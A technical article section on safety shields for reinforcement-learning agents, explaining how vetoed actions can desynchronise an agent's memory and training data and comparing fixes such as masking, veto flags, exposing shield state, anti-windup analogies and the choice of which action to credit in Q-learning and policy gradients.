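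None of these experiments includes a shield. A direct test would train two copies of a recurrent policy behind the same post-shield, giving one the proposed action as input and the other the executed action. No such comparison appears to have been published, so the size of the effect in trained networks is unknown. A network could also learn to rely less on its action input if vetoes were common in training, and the corridor arithmetic does not account for this.

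A similar problem can also arise in a world model, a learned network that predicts the agent's next latent state (a compressed description of the situation) from the current latent state and an action. If the shield blocks the proposed action, a prediction based on that action describes a future that did not happen. The damage depends on whether the agent carries that prediction into the next step. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026), a planner proposes an action and a filter either accepts it or applies a backup. Both compute the latent state from the current observation alone, so replacing the action introduces no error into the next step. A recurrent world model, which builds each latent state partly from the previous one, would keep the error until new observations corrected it.

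Transformers, the networks behind language models, have no hidden state of this kind. They read the whole sequence of past tokens instead, and can still form beliefs from it. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) reports that transformers trained to predict the interactions of two agents came to represent each agent's belief in their internal activations. To test whether the transformer used these representations, the researchers replaced them with beliefs from a different sequence of tokens. The transformer then predicted the next token of that other sequence almost as well as it normally predicted its own, and a partial replacement gave intermediate predictions. The experiment had no vetoes, but it shows that a belief from a history that did not happen can change a transformer's output, and that the change grows with the belief's strength.

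### Actions as evidence about the situation

Besides affecting the world, an action can be evidence of why someone chose it. If an experienced driver brakes for no visible reason, a passenger can infer a hazard ahead. The inference fails if something other than the driver applied the brakes.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how a model can make this mistake about its own actions. In the paper's smallest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model watches many of these games without being told where the prize is, and correctly learns that the opened box always contains the prize. When the model has to play, it doesn't know which box is right, so it picks box 1 at random. If it then treats its own choice as it would treat the expert's, it concludes that the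 prize must be in box 1 and predicts a win with certainty, although the true probability is one half.

Ortega and colleagues trace the mistake to one factor in Bayes' rule. Let θ be the hidden situation, here the position of the prize. Conditioning on the action, as one would for the expert, gives

*P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)*

Treating the action as an intervention, which they write *do(a)*, gives

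*P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a)*

The factor *P(a | θ)* is the probability that the expert would choose *a* in situation θ. It belongs in the calculation only if someone who knew θ chose the action. Under an intervention, the agent learns about θ from what followed the action, but not from the action itself.

The error builds up over repeated choices. Ortega and colleagues simulated a game with five levers, or arms, in which the best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. Their expert picks the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. A model that treats its own pull of arm 3 as the expert's therefore counts the pull as six-to-one evidence that arm 3 is better than any given alternative. A pull that pays nothing is only three-to-one evidence against arm 3, so the odds on arm 3 double every time it fails to pay.

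In one run of 20 rounds, the model that conditioned on its actions chose arm 3 in 19 rounds and collected five rewards, although arm 1 was the best. Another run settled mainly on arm 2, and a third found arm 1. When the model treated its actions as interventions, all three runs chose arm 1 in at least four of the last five rounds.

Ortega and colleagues do not discuss shields, but their argument extends to a substituted action, which neither the agent nor an expert chose. Suppose the corridor robot imitates human drivers who could see whether traffic was crossing ahead. The robot cannot see the traffic, and the road is busy half the time. The drivers waited in cell 3 nine times out of ten when the road was busy and one time in ten when it was clear. The robot proposes "forward", and the shield executes "stay" only because the two-step wait is not over. If the robot treats a recorded "stay"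 as a driver's decision, it concludes with probability 0.9 that the road is busy, and if it treats a recorded "forward" that way, it concludes with probability 0.9 that the road is clear. Neither action is evidence about the traffic here, so the probability that the road is busy should remain 0.5.

Recording the executed action therefore keeps the robot's position right but does not prevent this second mistake. To prevent it, the robot would also have to record that the shield chose the action. Ortega and colleagues recommend treating a symbol and its intervened version as different symbols, but they note that with two possible values at each step, this raises the number of distinct histories of length three from 8 to 64.

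A veto can be informative, though. If the shield had a camera and blocked "forward" only when traffic was crossing, a veto would show that the road was busy. The robot should then update its belief using the probability that the shield would block the action in each situation, instead of the probability that a driver would have chosen it. Ortega and colleagues stress that working out the effect of an intervention requires knowing what caused what. If the robot doesn't know whether the shield uses a timer or a camera, it doesn't know how much a veto should change its belief.

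Conventional reinforcement learning mostly avoids the problem. Ortega and colleagues explain that it treats an action as a setting that selects which probabilities apply, without modelling why the action occurred. The belief update at the start of this section works this way, since it has no factor for the probability of choosing *a*. The problem can arise in agents that learn by predicting someone else's recorded behaviour, including language models. Even for them, the effect is small when the observations reveal the hidden situation.

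Later work confirms the mistake but reaches a somewhat different conclusion about how to fix it. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) used a similar five-armed game, run for 2,000 steps, to compare two kinds of imitation. An off-policy learner only fits the expert's recorded data, while an on-policy learner also acts and learns from the results. In the settings where the off-policy learner failed, it picked an arm at random and kept repeating it, so it was right one time in five. A small change in how noisy the expert or the feedback was could turn success into failure. The on-policy learner matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information.

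Swamy and colleagues also trained simulated running robots that had to match a speed only the expert could see. The off-policy learner performed worse with the last five steps of history than with none. The on-policy learner showed no sharp decline. A longer memory therefore doesn't protect an agent that misreads who chose the actions in it.

*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) groups these delusions with a well-known failure in automated driving. The dashboard brake light comes on when the expert brakes for a hazard, so an imitator that sees the light may learn to brake whenever it is on. If a shield can apply the brakes, such an imitator might keep braking after the shield releases them.

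Ortega and colleagues' solution needs an expert who can say what they would have done at each step of the learner's own play. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, argue that the expert is unnecessary. They prove that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions and their outcomes eliminates the delusions in the limit, and in their small experiments with sequence models, the delusions decreased. If the same reasoning holds for substituted actions, the retraining data would have to include the shield's substitutions, because a model cannot learn what a substituted action means from runs that contain none.

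### Permissions that depend on the past

When a safety rule depends on history, as the corridor's two-step wait does, the shield has a state that the agent may not see. The true state is then the pair (*s*, *q*), where *s* is the environment's state and *q* is the shield's. An agent that observes only *s* faces a POMDP, even though the environment alone is an MDP.

In *Pure-Past Action Masking*, Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues write such rules as statements about the past. Their rule for Alshiekh and colleagues' water tank lets the agent open a closed valve only if the water level is within its limit and the valve has been closed for the previous two seconds. Suppose the level is 50 litres and the valve is closed. The rule forbids opening the valve if it closed a moment ago but allows it if it closed a minute ago. An agent that sees only the level and the valve's position receives the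 same observation in both cases.

A hidden *q* does not always hurt the agent's performance. The corridor robot can propose "forward" until it gets through, which is as fast as the two-step wait permits. The tank controller, however, has to decide when to close the valve, which it may soon need to open again. If it cannot tell how long the valve has been closed, it cannot tell how soon fresh water will be available, and may have to keep the tank fuller than it otherwise would. Pre-shielding helps only in part, because the list of allowed actions shows what the shield permits now but not necessarily when that will change.

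The missing information, which Alshiekh and colleagues assume the learner can see, is often small. Varricchione and colleagues prove that the agent needs only the current truth value of each part of the rule, such as "the valve was closed one second ago". The number of features this adds to the agent's observation grows only linearly with the rule's length. An agent with a memory could try to work out these values itself, but it would need to know which actions ran.

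A phantom action can therefore make the agent wrong about both the tank and the shield. Suppose the agent sees the water level but not the valve. It proposes "open" one second after closing the valve, the shield keeps the valve closed, and the agent records "open". The agent now believes that the tank is filling and that the shield will not let it close the valve for three seconds. In reality the valve is closed, and the shield will soon allow the agent to open it. The next reading may not reveal the mistake, because the level can stay unchanged whether the valve is open or closed. In Alshiekh and colleagues' specification, 0 to 1 litre flows out each second and an open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres, so the level changes by 0 to +2 litres a second with the valve open and by −1 to 0 with it closed.

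## How can the agent's memory be kept in line with what was executed?

The "open" command in the water tank example misleads the agent because the agent records it before the shield blocks it. A designer can keep the agent from proposing actions the shield would block, have it wait for the shield's decision before recording an action, or undo the entry afterwards. The designer can also give the agent the shield's own state, because the agent can't infer what the shield will permit next from an accurate record of past actions alone.

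### Masking before the choice

Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, write the policy of an agent under pre-shielding as

*π′(a | s) = π(a | s) S(s, a) / Z*

Here *S(s, a)* is 1 if the action is safe and 0 otherwise, and *Z* is the total probability that the original policy π gives to safe actions. If π gives three actions probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the shield forbids the first, the probabilities of the other two rise to 0.75 and 0.25. The agent draws its action from π′, so the action it remembers is the one that runs.

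A pre-shield has to check every available action before each decision, whereas a post-shield checks only one. It also has to receive the agent's chosen action, because the pre-shield of Alshiekh and colleagues uses that choice to update its state.

Masking fails if no action is safe. Shperberg and colleagues then hand control to a default policy, and the agent must record that policy's action as it would record a substitute after a veto. Varricchione and colleagues assume that the rules always permit at least one action, and Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields always do.

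A mask can also be wrong. Shperberg and colleagues build theirs during learning by adding each catastrophic state-action pair to a table after an agent has tried it. To save storage space, they suggest using a Bloom filter, a compact table that never loses a stored pair but occasionally flags a safe pair as catastrophic. Such an error removes a useful action from the agent's options, but the agent's memory stays accurate because the agent still executes the action it chooses.

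Finally, the situation may change between the listing and the execution, for instance if a vehicle appears. If the designer adds a second check at execution, vetoes can occur again, and the agent again needs a way to record them.

### Updating memory after the verdict

With a post-shield, the simplest fix is to update the memory once per step, using the executed action. Alshiekh and colleagues' design already returns that action to the agent. The version below adds a veto flag, a bit that is 1 if the shield changed the action.

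```
h ← initial memory;  e ← none;  v ← 0
at each step:
    o ← new observation
    h ← update(h, e, v, o)     # last executed action and its flag
    p ← choose from policy(h)  # the proposal stays out of h
    e ← shield(p)              # the action that will run
    v ← 1 if e differs from p, otherwise 0
    execute e
```

When the corridor robot arrives in cell 3 and proposes "forward", the shield returns "stay", so *e* is "stay" and *v* is 1. At the next step the robot updates its belief with these values and the new sensor reading, and the belief correctly remains on cell 3.

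The robot can track its position from the executed action, and the flag keeps a robot that imitates drivers from treating the shield's "stay" as a driver's reaction to traffic. For numerical commands, a one-bit flag doesn't show how large the correction was, but a network that receives both commands, like Cinun and Hu's, can compute the difference. A monitor that holds actions back, like the one in the payment example, would need a third flag value for "pending" and a second message once it releases or drops the action.

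The shield has to report the executed action to the agent before the next memory update. A transparent filter does not do this, but it already has the action it passes on, so a designer can usually add the report with a few lines of code. If nobody can modify the shield, the agent can measure the action's result, such as the speed of its wheels. It can also run its own copy of the shield, but this works only while the copy matches the original.

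A network trained without vetoes has no learned response to a flag of 1. The flag also doesn't encode the reason for the veto, so the robot still can't tell a shield with a timer from one with a camera.

The procedure also assumes that choosing a proposal leaves the memory *h* unchanged. This is true of an ordinary recurrent policy, which updates its hidden state from the last action and the new observation, then computes a proposal from that state. The assumption fails for a planner that advances its belief as soon as it picks an action, and for a transformer that writes the action into the sequence it reads at the next step.

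### Restoring the memory after a veto

An agent of that kind can save its memory before it proposes an action. If the shield vetoes the action, the agent restores the saved copy and chooses again; otherwise, it keeps the new memory.

For this to work, the shield has to reject a proposal without executing a substitute and respond quickly enough to allow several attempts within one time step. The agent also has to restore everything the proposal changed, including any predictions its planner has stored.

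The restored agent may propose the same action again. If its policy is deterministic, the same memory and observation always produce the same action, so the shield blocks it every time. If the policy is random and proposes an unsafe action with probability 0.9, the agent needs ten attempts on average to propose a safe one, and there is a 12% chance that the first 20 all fail.

An agent that draws from π until the shield accepts an action will pick each safe action with probability *π(a | s) / Z*, just as it would under the masked policy above. Retrying therefore has no advantage over masking if the shield can list the safe actions. It is useful when the shield can judge only one proposal at a time, or when there are too many actions to list.

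The agent can break the loop by keeping a list of the actions refused in the current step, outside the memory it restores, and excluding those actions from its next choice. If three actions are unsafe, it then needs at most four attempts.

Ranked proposals achieve this in a single message. Alshiekh and colleagues propose a variant in which the agent sends the shield a list of some or all actions in order of preference. The shield executes the first safe action on the list and chooses its own only if none is safe. The corridor robot might send "forward, stay", and the shield would execute "stay". The shield still has to report which action it executed, and an agent with continuous commands can rank only a small sample of them.

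Restoring the memory can also discard useful information. For example, a veto from a shield with a camera can be evidence of traffic. The robot should therefore remove the blocked move from its memory but add the veto as a new observation.

An agent with an accurate memory can still propose the same blocked action at every time step. Suppose the rule bars cell 4 permanently and the robot's policy depends only on its cell number. The robot proposes "forward", the shield executes "stay", and the next observation is identical, so the robot proposes "forward" again.

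*Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) describes a continuous counterpart. Its safety filters change a controller's command as little as possible, but the filtered system can come to rest where the controller alone would not have stopped. Some of these resting points are stable, so the system returns to them after a small disturbance. An agent that remembers its veto flags at least has the information to detect that it is stuck.

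### Giving the agent the shield's state

When permissions depend on the past, the designer can add the shield's state *q* to the agent's observation. The corridor robot would then see (cell 3, 0 steps waited), (cell 3, 1 step waited) and (cell 3, 2 steps waited) as different situations.

Varricchione and colleagues use *v*, the current truth values of the parts of the rules, to keep the agent's memory in line with what was executed. Their Theorem 1 shows that with *v*, a policy without memory does as well as one that uses the whole history.

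The proof combines the environment's state *s* and the truth values *v* into one MDP. The truth values determine which actions the rules permit now and, together with the next observation, what the next truth values will be. Two histories that end in the same pair (*s*, *v*) therefore offer the same actions, with the same rewards and the same probabilities for what follows, so the policy can treat them alike without losing reward. The proof assumes that the mask can observe every fact its rules mention.

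In one of their test tasks, a robot on a five-by-five grid serves four guests, each of whom may have one snack and one drink, with no alcohol for children. The robot cannot remember whom it has served. The rules depend on eight facts about the past: whether each guest has already had a snack and whether each has had a drink. Representing these facts takes eight more inputs in a neural network, or up to 256 times as many rows in a table of values.

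In ten training runs, the masked robot learned the task faster than a robot that only received extra reward for obeying the rules. The second robot broke the rules a median of 164.5 times. This comparison doesn't show how much the added inputs helped, because the two robots also differed in whether unsafe actions were blocked.

The shield has to expose its state in a form the agent can use. The game from which Alshiekh and colleagues derive their water tank shield has 602 states, and a state number alone would not indicate which states are similar. An input such as "the valve closed one second ago" is directly informative. If the designer later installs a different shield, the inputs change meaning and the agent needs retraining.

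The shield's state covers only what the shield tracks. If the corridor cells look alike, the robot cannot work out which cell it is in from a count of steps at a standstill, so it still needs to record its executed actions.

The shield's state can also be wrong, because it updates based on the action the shield outputs rather than the physical result. If the tank's valve jams open, the shield counts the seconds since a closing that never happened, and the agent receives that false count.

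### Integrator windup in control engineering

Control engineers met a similar mismatch long before shields for learning agents existed. Many industrial controllers compute their command by adding two terms. One is proportional to the current error, the gap between the target and the measurement. The other, the integral term, accumulates past errors, so a persistent gap produces a steadily stronger command.

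Every actuator has limits, however, such as a throttle's fully open position. Åström and Murray (2020) explain in *Feedback Systems* that once the command exceeds the limit, the actuator stays there regardless of the controller's output. The error persists, so the integral term keeps growing, which engineers call integrator windup.

In one example, a car on cruise control meets a 6° slope after 5 seconds. The throttle opens fully and the car slowly regains speed, reaching the target speed at 25 seconds. By then the integral term is so large that the throttle stays fully open. The car overshoots and settles at the target speed only at 40 seconds.

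Anti-windup methods correct the controller's internal state. The simplest, clamping, stops the accumulation while the actuator is at its limit. Another early method is back-calculation, which *Optimal PID and Antiwindup Control Design as a Reinforcement Learning Problem* (2020) traces to work by Fertik and Ross in 1967. Let *e* be the error, *z* the integral term, *c* the commanded value and *u* the value the actuator applies. With time steps of length Δt, the controller computes

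*c = kₚ e + z*

*z ← z + Δt [ kᵢ e + kₐ (u − c) ]*

The constants *kₚ* and *kᵢ* set the strength of the two ordinary terms, and *kₐ* that of the correction. When the command is within the limits, *u* equals *c* and the correction is zero. When the command is too large, *u − c* is negative and the correction reduces *z*. Åström and Murray use *kₐ* = 2 for the cruise control, which eliminates the large overshoot. They warn against much larger values because measurement noise could then reset the integral term by mistake.

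In a short example of this effect, with invented numbers, a robot must stop at a mark 4 metres away while a shield caps its speed at 1 metre per second. The constants are *kₚ* = 0.5 and *kᵢ* = 0.125, each step lasts one second, and *z* starts at 0. The corrected controller also has *kₐ* = 1.

| Time (s) | Position, uncorrected (m) | Commanded speed, uncorrected (m/s) | Position, corrected (m) | Commanded speed, corrected (m/s) |
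|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.88 | 2.00 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 2.88 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 1.25 | 3.56 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 0.75 | 4.05 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 5.75 | 0.25 | 4.34 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 6.00 | −0.09 | 4.49 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 5.91 | −0.30 | 4.51 | −0.05 |

After 4 seconds the uncorrected robot is on the mark and its error is zero, but its integral term of 1.25 still commands more than full speed, so it overshoots by 2 metres. The corrected robot's integral term is 0.27 at that time, and it overshoots by about half a metre.

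Back-calculation needs a numerical difference between the two commands, so it suits projection but not a choice between "forward" and "stay". Åström and Murray describe a second method that also applies to such choices. Many controllers contain an observer, which estimates the system's state from past commands and measurements, much as a belief update does. When the actuator saturates, the observer receives the commanded input, but the system receives the limited one. The remedy is to pass the command through a model of the actuator and give the observer the result, which is the same correction as updating a belief with the executed action.

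Åström and Murray also describe using this feedback when a human operator takes over. It makes the idle controller's output follow the operator's input, so the system does not jerk when automatic control resumes. A shield that runs a backup controller for many steps creates a similar situation, because the agent has to resume from a state it did not bring about.

For controllers with a more general internal state, *Deep unfolding-based output feedback control design for linear systems with input saturation* (2020) uses a matrix of gains to add a correction term to the whole state. A designer could in principle correct a recurrent network's hidden state the same way. But the hidden state's components have no known physical meaning, so it is easier to give the network the executed action as an input and let training determine its effect.

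Anti-windup corrects the controller's state, but the controller's command may still differ from the one applied. *Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers* (2021) analyses a scheme that settles at the best achievable operating point. Only the limited input is optimal there, and the command the controller computes still differs from it. A log of commands would therefore be misleading about what was applied, even for a controller that works well.

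Some research connects anti-windup with safety filters. *Integrator Anti-Windup Design for Servo-Controllers with Position Constraints* (2025) derives its correction from control barrier functions, which many safety filters are based on, and tests it in simulation. *Safe Supervisory Control of Soft Robot Actuators* (2022) includes a controller that accumulates the difference between attempted and applied inputs, but that difference comes from the actuator's limits, not a safety veto.

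*Model-Based Data-Efficient and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also combines anti-windup with learning. It estimates a model of the system from data and uses it in a speed controller with a conventional anti-windup loop, but the state that needs correcting is still an ordinary integral term.

Windup can also occur in a learned policy's average command. *Trajectory Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning in High-Level Action Spaces* (2021) considers policies that output this average and sample commands around it. Every sample beyond the actuator's limit has the same effect as one at the limit. If commands at the limit earn good rewards, training can push the average far past it, until the policy almost never samples a command within the range and stops exploring.

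The remedy is to penalize the policy during training when its average command passes a threshold just inside the limit, with a penalty that grows with the square of the excess. In a simulated space shuttle re-entry, the policy trained with this penalty reached its terminal target in all 1,000 test flights. An otherwise identical policy trained without it performed poorly, and its average command drifted past the limit in several parts of the flight and never came back. This windup is in the network's weights, so feeding the executed action into the agent's memory would not remove it.

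### A replay test

After applying one of these methods, a designer still needs to check that the agent's memory reflects the executed actions. The following replay test is a proposal, not an established procedure.

1. Run the agent behind its shield with its weights fixed. At every step, log the observation, the proposed action, the executed action, the veto flag and any mask or shield state the agent receives. Also log the agent's hidden state and its probabilities for the next action.
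2. Start a fresh copy of the agent with the same weights and the same initial memory.
3. Feed the copy the logged observations, executed actions, flags and other shield inputs in order. The copy computes its action probabilities but never chooses an action.
4. At each step, measure the distance between the two hidden states and the difference between the two sets of action probabilities.

A suitable measure for the probabilities is

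*D = ½ Σₐ | π_live(a) − π_replay(a) |*

which is 0 if the two agents would behave identically and 1 if they have no action in common. Until the first veto, any difference should be no larger than the rounding error, which the designer can estimate by replaying the same log twice. A jump right after a veto shows that the live agent recorded something other than the executed action.

The same measure works for beliefs. In the corridor example, a live robot that recorded "forward" assigns cell 4 a probability of 0.69, while its replayed copy assigns 0, a difference of 0.69. To find the cause, the designer can feed the proposed actions to another copy. If the live agent matches that copy, the agent has been recording its proposals.

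The two measurements can disagree. The hidden states may differ without affecting the agent's choices, or a small difference between them may change the preferred action. If the agent restores its memory after a veto, the test also shows whether the restoration was complete, because the copy never made the refused proposals.

An agent can pass this test and still have a poor memory. A network that ignores its action input passes automatically, even if it loses track of its position. An agent that treats the shield's substitutes as its own choices also passes, because the replayed copy makes the same mistake. To detect such errors, the designer would have to compare the agent's memory with the environment's true state, which is usually possible only in a simulator.

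## Which action should the value estimates and training data credit?

Even an agent with an accurate memory needs a rule for what to learn from a veto. The reward and next state resulted from the executed action, but the policy chose the proposed one. The agent can record the outcome under either action or both, and it can add a penalty for the veto. The right choice depends on the learning algorithm. A critic can learn from any executed action, whereas a policy gradient needs the action the policy sampled, even if the shield blocked it.

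### One vetoed step, recorded five ways

Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways to record a step on which the shield intervenes. "Naive" stores the proposed action with the reward received, while "adaption penalty" stores the proposed action with a reduced reward. "Safe action" stores the executed action with the reward received, and "both" stores the executed action with its reward and the proposed action with the reduced one.

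A single Q-learning update shows how much the choice matters. Suppose the corridor robot arrives in cell 3 and proposes "forward", but the shield executes "stay". The robot can see the shield's count, so its next state is cell 3 with one step waited. Let both action values on arrival be 0, the learning rate 0.5, the discount factor 0.9, the reward 1 and the best value in the next state 2. The target is then 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, and the action value that receives it moves halfway there, from 0 to 1.4. A penalty of 1 with no next-state term instead gives a target of −1, which moves the action value to −0.5.

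| Record of the vetoed step | Value of "forward" | Value of "stay" | Next proposal on arrival in cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executed action, reward | 0 | 1.4 | stay |
| Proposed action, reward | 1.4 | 0 | forward |
| Proposed action, penalty | −0.5 | 0 | stay |
| Executed action, reward; proposed action, penalty | −0.5 | 1.4 | stay |
| Executed action, reward; proposed action, same reward | 1.4 | 1.4 | either |

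The last column assumes that the robot always proposes its highest-valued action. A robot that credits only the proposed action learns that "forward" earns a high reward here, so it proposes "forward" again. The shield again executes "stay", and the robot stands still, as it would if it had proposed "stay" itself. While the shield is running, a robot that proposes "forward" and one that proposes "stay" differ only in how many vetoes they cause.

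The penalty alone also leads to "stay", but only because 0 is higher than −0.5. The robot has learned nothing about what staying is worth. If it could also reverse, it would have no reason to prefer one untried action to the other.

The form of the penalty also matters. If the designer subtracts the penalty from the reward and keeps the next-state term, the target is 1 − 1 + 1.8 = 1.8, and "forward" rises to 0.9. A robot that makes only this update keeps proposing "forward" despite the penalty. If it also credits "stay" with 1.4, it proposes "stay" instead.

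Crediting only the executed action has a different weakness. The agent never updates its value estimate for an action that the shield always blocks. Each step in the corridor gives a reward of −1, and early in training every estimate is 0. The estimate for "stay" then falls to −0.5 while "forward" remains at 0, so the robot prefers the action the shield blocks. In a state where every permitted action leads to a negative return, it would keep proposing "forward" indefinitely, because the estimate for "forward" would stay at 0.

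A neural critic extrapolates to actions missing from its training data, sometimes badly. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes this problem for a critic that estimates safety instead of reward. The critic's replay buffer holds only the actions of a cautious safety policy, which might never grasp a bag. The buffer therefore contains few examples of a robot dragging the bag along a table, yet the safety filter relies on the critic to evaluate such actions.

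### What Alshiekh and colleagues proposed

In the post-shielding design of Alshiekh and colleagues, the agent always updates the executed action with the reward. It can assign the vetoed proposal either a punishment or the same reward as the executed action. These two options correspond to the last two rows of the table.

Sharing the reward lets unsafe proposals remain in the final policy. When the agent arrives in cell 3, the shield always changes "forward" to "stay", so the two proposals have the same consequences and end up with the same value, and a policy that proposes either one is equally good. Alshiekh and colleagues accept this because the agent never has to learn to avoid an unsafe action that the shield always corrects.

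Punishment steers the agent away from unsafe actions, but Alshiekh and colleagues don't guarantee that it eliminates them all. For example, the agent may never have tried a particular unsafe action in a rarely visited state. With either option, the shield has to stay on after training.

Both options extend to ranked proposals. If the agent submits three actions and all three are unsafe, it can make four updates from one step, one for the executed action and one for each refused proposal. Alshiekh and colleagues tried this with tabular Q-learning on a 15-by-9 grid, where a robot had to visit two regions while another agent circled the centre. Only the shielded robot that ranked three actions and received no punishment found the optimal path. The shielded versions with a single proposal or with punishments settled on a worse path.

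The extra updates plausibly explain the advantage over single proposals. It is less clear why punishment hurt. When values are stored in a table, punishing "forward" does not change the value of "stay", and the Q-learning rule uses the maximum value, which excludes the punished entry. With enough exploration, the best path should therefore be the same with or without punishment. The result comes from one small grid and may reflect the speed of learning more than the policy the agent eventually learns.

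### Why a policy gradient needs the proposed action

Q-learning can credit the executed action because its update rule does not include the probability of choosing that action. The reward and next state are a fair sample of what "stay" does, whether the agent or the shield chose it. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) therefore allows an off-policy learner to treat the filter as an expert and store the filter's action, but requires on-policy algorithms to store the action the agent proposed.

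The on-policy algorithms they have in mind, such as PPO, adjust the policy's probabilities directly. They make an action more likely if it led to a high return and less likely if it led to a low one. Ghoshana Bista's 2026 textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the simplest method of this kind, REINFORCE. For a single action it changes the policy's parameters in the direction

*(R − b) ∇ log π(a | s)*

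Here *R* is the return, *b* is a baseline such as the average return, and *∇ log π(a | s)* is the direction that makes action *a* more likely.

To see which action belongs in the formula, let *F(s, p)* be the action the shield executes when the agent proposes *p*. The expected return from a single decision is *J = Σₚ π(p | s) R(F(s, p))*. Because *∇π = π ∇ log π*, its gradient is

*∇J = Σₚ π(p | s) ∇ log π(p | s) R(F(s, p))*

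This is an average over proposals drawn from π, so the agent can estimate it by sampling a proposal and multiplying the resulting return by *∇ log π* of the proposal. The executed action affects only the return. If the agent uses the executed action inside the logarithm instead of the proposal, it estimates a different quantity.

An invented example shows the size of this bias. In cell 3, the policy proposes "forward" with probability 0.6 and "stay" and "reverse" with probability 0.2 each. The shield replaces "forward" with "stay". Staying gives a return of 1 and reversing gives 0. The policy computes its probabilities from one adjustable score per action, and the table shows the average direction in which REINFORCE without a baseline moves each score. The last column repeats the calculation with both returns lowered by 2, to −1 for staying and −2 for reversing.

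| Action | Proposal credited (either pair of returns) | Executed action credited, returns 1 and 0 | Executed action credited, returns −1 and −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| forward | +0.12 | −0.48 | +0.72 |
| stay | +0.04 | +0.64 | −0.56 |
| reverse | −0.16 | −0.16 | −0.16 |

When the agent credits its proposals, "forward" and "stay" both gain, since both lead to the better return. When it credits the executed action, "forward" falls in one case and rises steeply in the other, although the actions compare in the same way in both. A designer might welcome the erroneous fall, because it steers the agent away from a vetoed action. But where the agent loses a point on most steps, as in the corridor, returns are often negative, and the same error can steer the agent towards the vetoed action.

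A baseline equal to the average return makes the two cases agree but leaves a bias. "Forward" then gets 0 instead of 0.12, and "stay" gets 0.16 instead of 0.04. If the estimate were correct, subtracting a baseline would not change its average.

PPO adds a second complication because it uses each batch for several updates and weights each action by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the agent sampled it. This ratio should be 1 before the first update. If the agent stored the probability of "forward" (0.6) but later looks up the probability of "stay" (0.2), the ratio starts at 0.33.

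With continuous commands, the ratio can start much further from 1. Suppose a robot draws its speed from a normal distribution with a mean of 2 metres per second and a standard deviation of 0.3. It proposes 2, and the shield projects this to 1.2. The ratio starts at about 0.03. PPO stops making an action less likely once its ratio has fallen far enough, so if the return was below average, this step would contribute nothing to the policy update from the outset.

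PPO's critic estimates the value of states, not actions, so it does not raise the same question. Some on-policy methods, such as SARSA, avoid the question altogether. SARSA updates a table of action values from the agent's current behaviour and has no probability term, so it can credit the executed action. In Alshiekh and colleagues' water tank experiment, SARSA and Q-learning both reached an optimal policy sooner with a shield than without one.

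A policy gradient can also use the executed action if the agent knows the probability that the policy and shield together produce it. For "stay", this probability is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. To calculate it, the agent has to know every proposal the shield would turn into "stay", which is hard when the filter is transparent.

Masking makes this calculation unnecessary because the agent executes every action it proposes. The agent only has to store the masked probability from Shperberg and colleagues' formula instead of the original probability. For "stay", that means storing 0.5 instead of 0.2.

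### Training a drone behind a filter

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues studied PPO on a Crazyflie 2.0, a small quadrotor. Their filter simulates the next 20 steps and changes the proposed command only as much as needed to leave a safe way to continue. They used the proposed-action record, so the training data pair each proposed command with the reward and next state that the corrected command produced.

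They examined three changes to ordinary training: filtering the actions, penalizing the squared size of the correction, and starting each episode from a state the filter can keep safe. They trained every combination with five random seeds. The simulated drone had to fly a figure eight in five seconds and could earn up to one point for each of its 250 commands. The position limits were 5% tighter than the figure, so the drone could not follow it exactly without breaking them. Each policy then flew from 100 starting points with the filter on.

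| Training method | Return in simulation (maximum 250) | Training steps that broke a limit |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | 200.2 | 82.8% |
| No changes, best-tuned penalty for breaking limits | 210.3 | 67.0% |
| All three changes, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 0.22% |

The returns had standard deviations of 14 to 17 points, so the advantage over the best-tuned penalty is small, but the difference in safety during training is far larger. Training with the changes also passed a return of 200 after 2.5 times fewer environment interactions, although each training step took about five times as long. Penalizing corrections too strongly reduced the return, to 202.4 at a weight of 100.

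Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues then tested each policy in five flights on a real drone. The maximum return was 375. The policy trained without the changes averaged 263.5, and the one trained with them averaged 316.1. A policy trained without the filter but with a penalty for breaking limits averaged 311.7.

These results show the benefit of training behind a filter, but they don't compare different choices of which action to record, because PPO used the proposed action throughout. Krasowski and colleagues tested several algorithms and found that penalizing the agent whenever the shield intervened improved training. That finding supports the penalty but doesn't show which action should receive the ordinary reward.

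### Filtered actor-critic methods in 2026

*Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* applies the executed-action record to soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm for continuous commands. In SAC the actor is the policy. The critic learns from executed commands, and its target also takes the filter into account:

*y = r + γ [ Q(s′, F(s′, p′)) − β log π(p′ | s′) ]*

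Here *p′* is a new proposal from the current actor in the next state, and *F* is the filter. The last term is SAC's usual bonus for keeping the policy random, scaled by β. *Q* is the lower of two critics' estimates.

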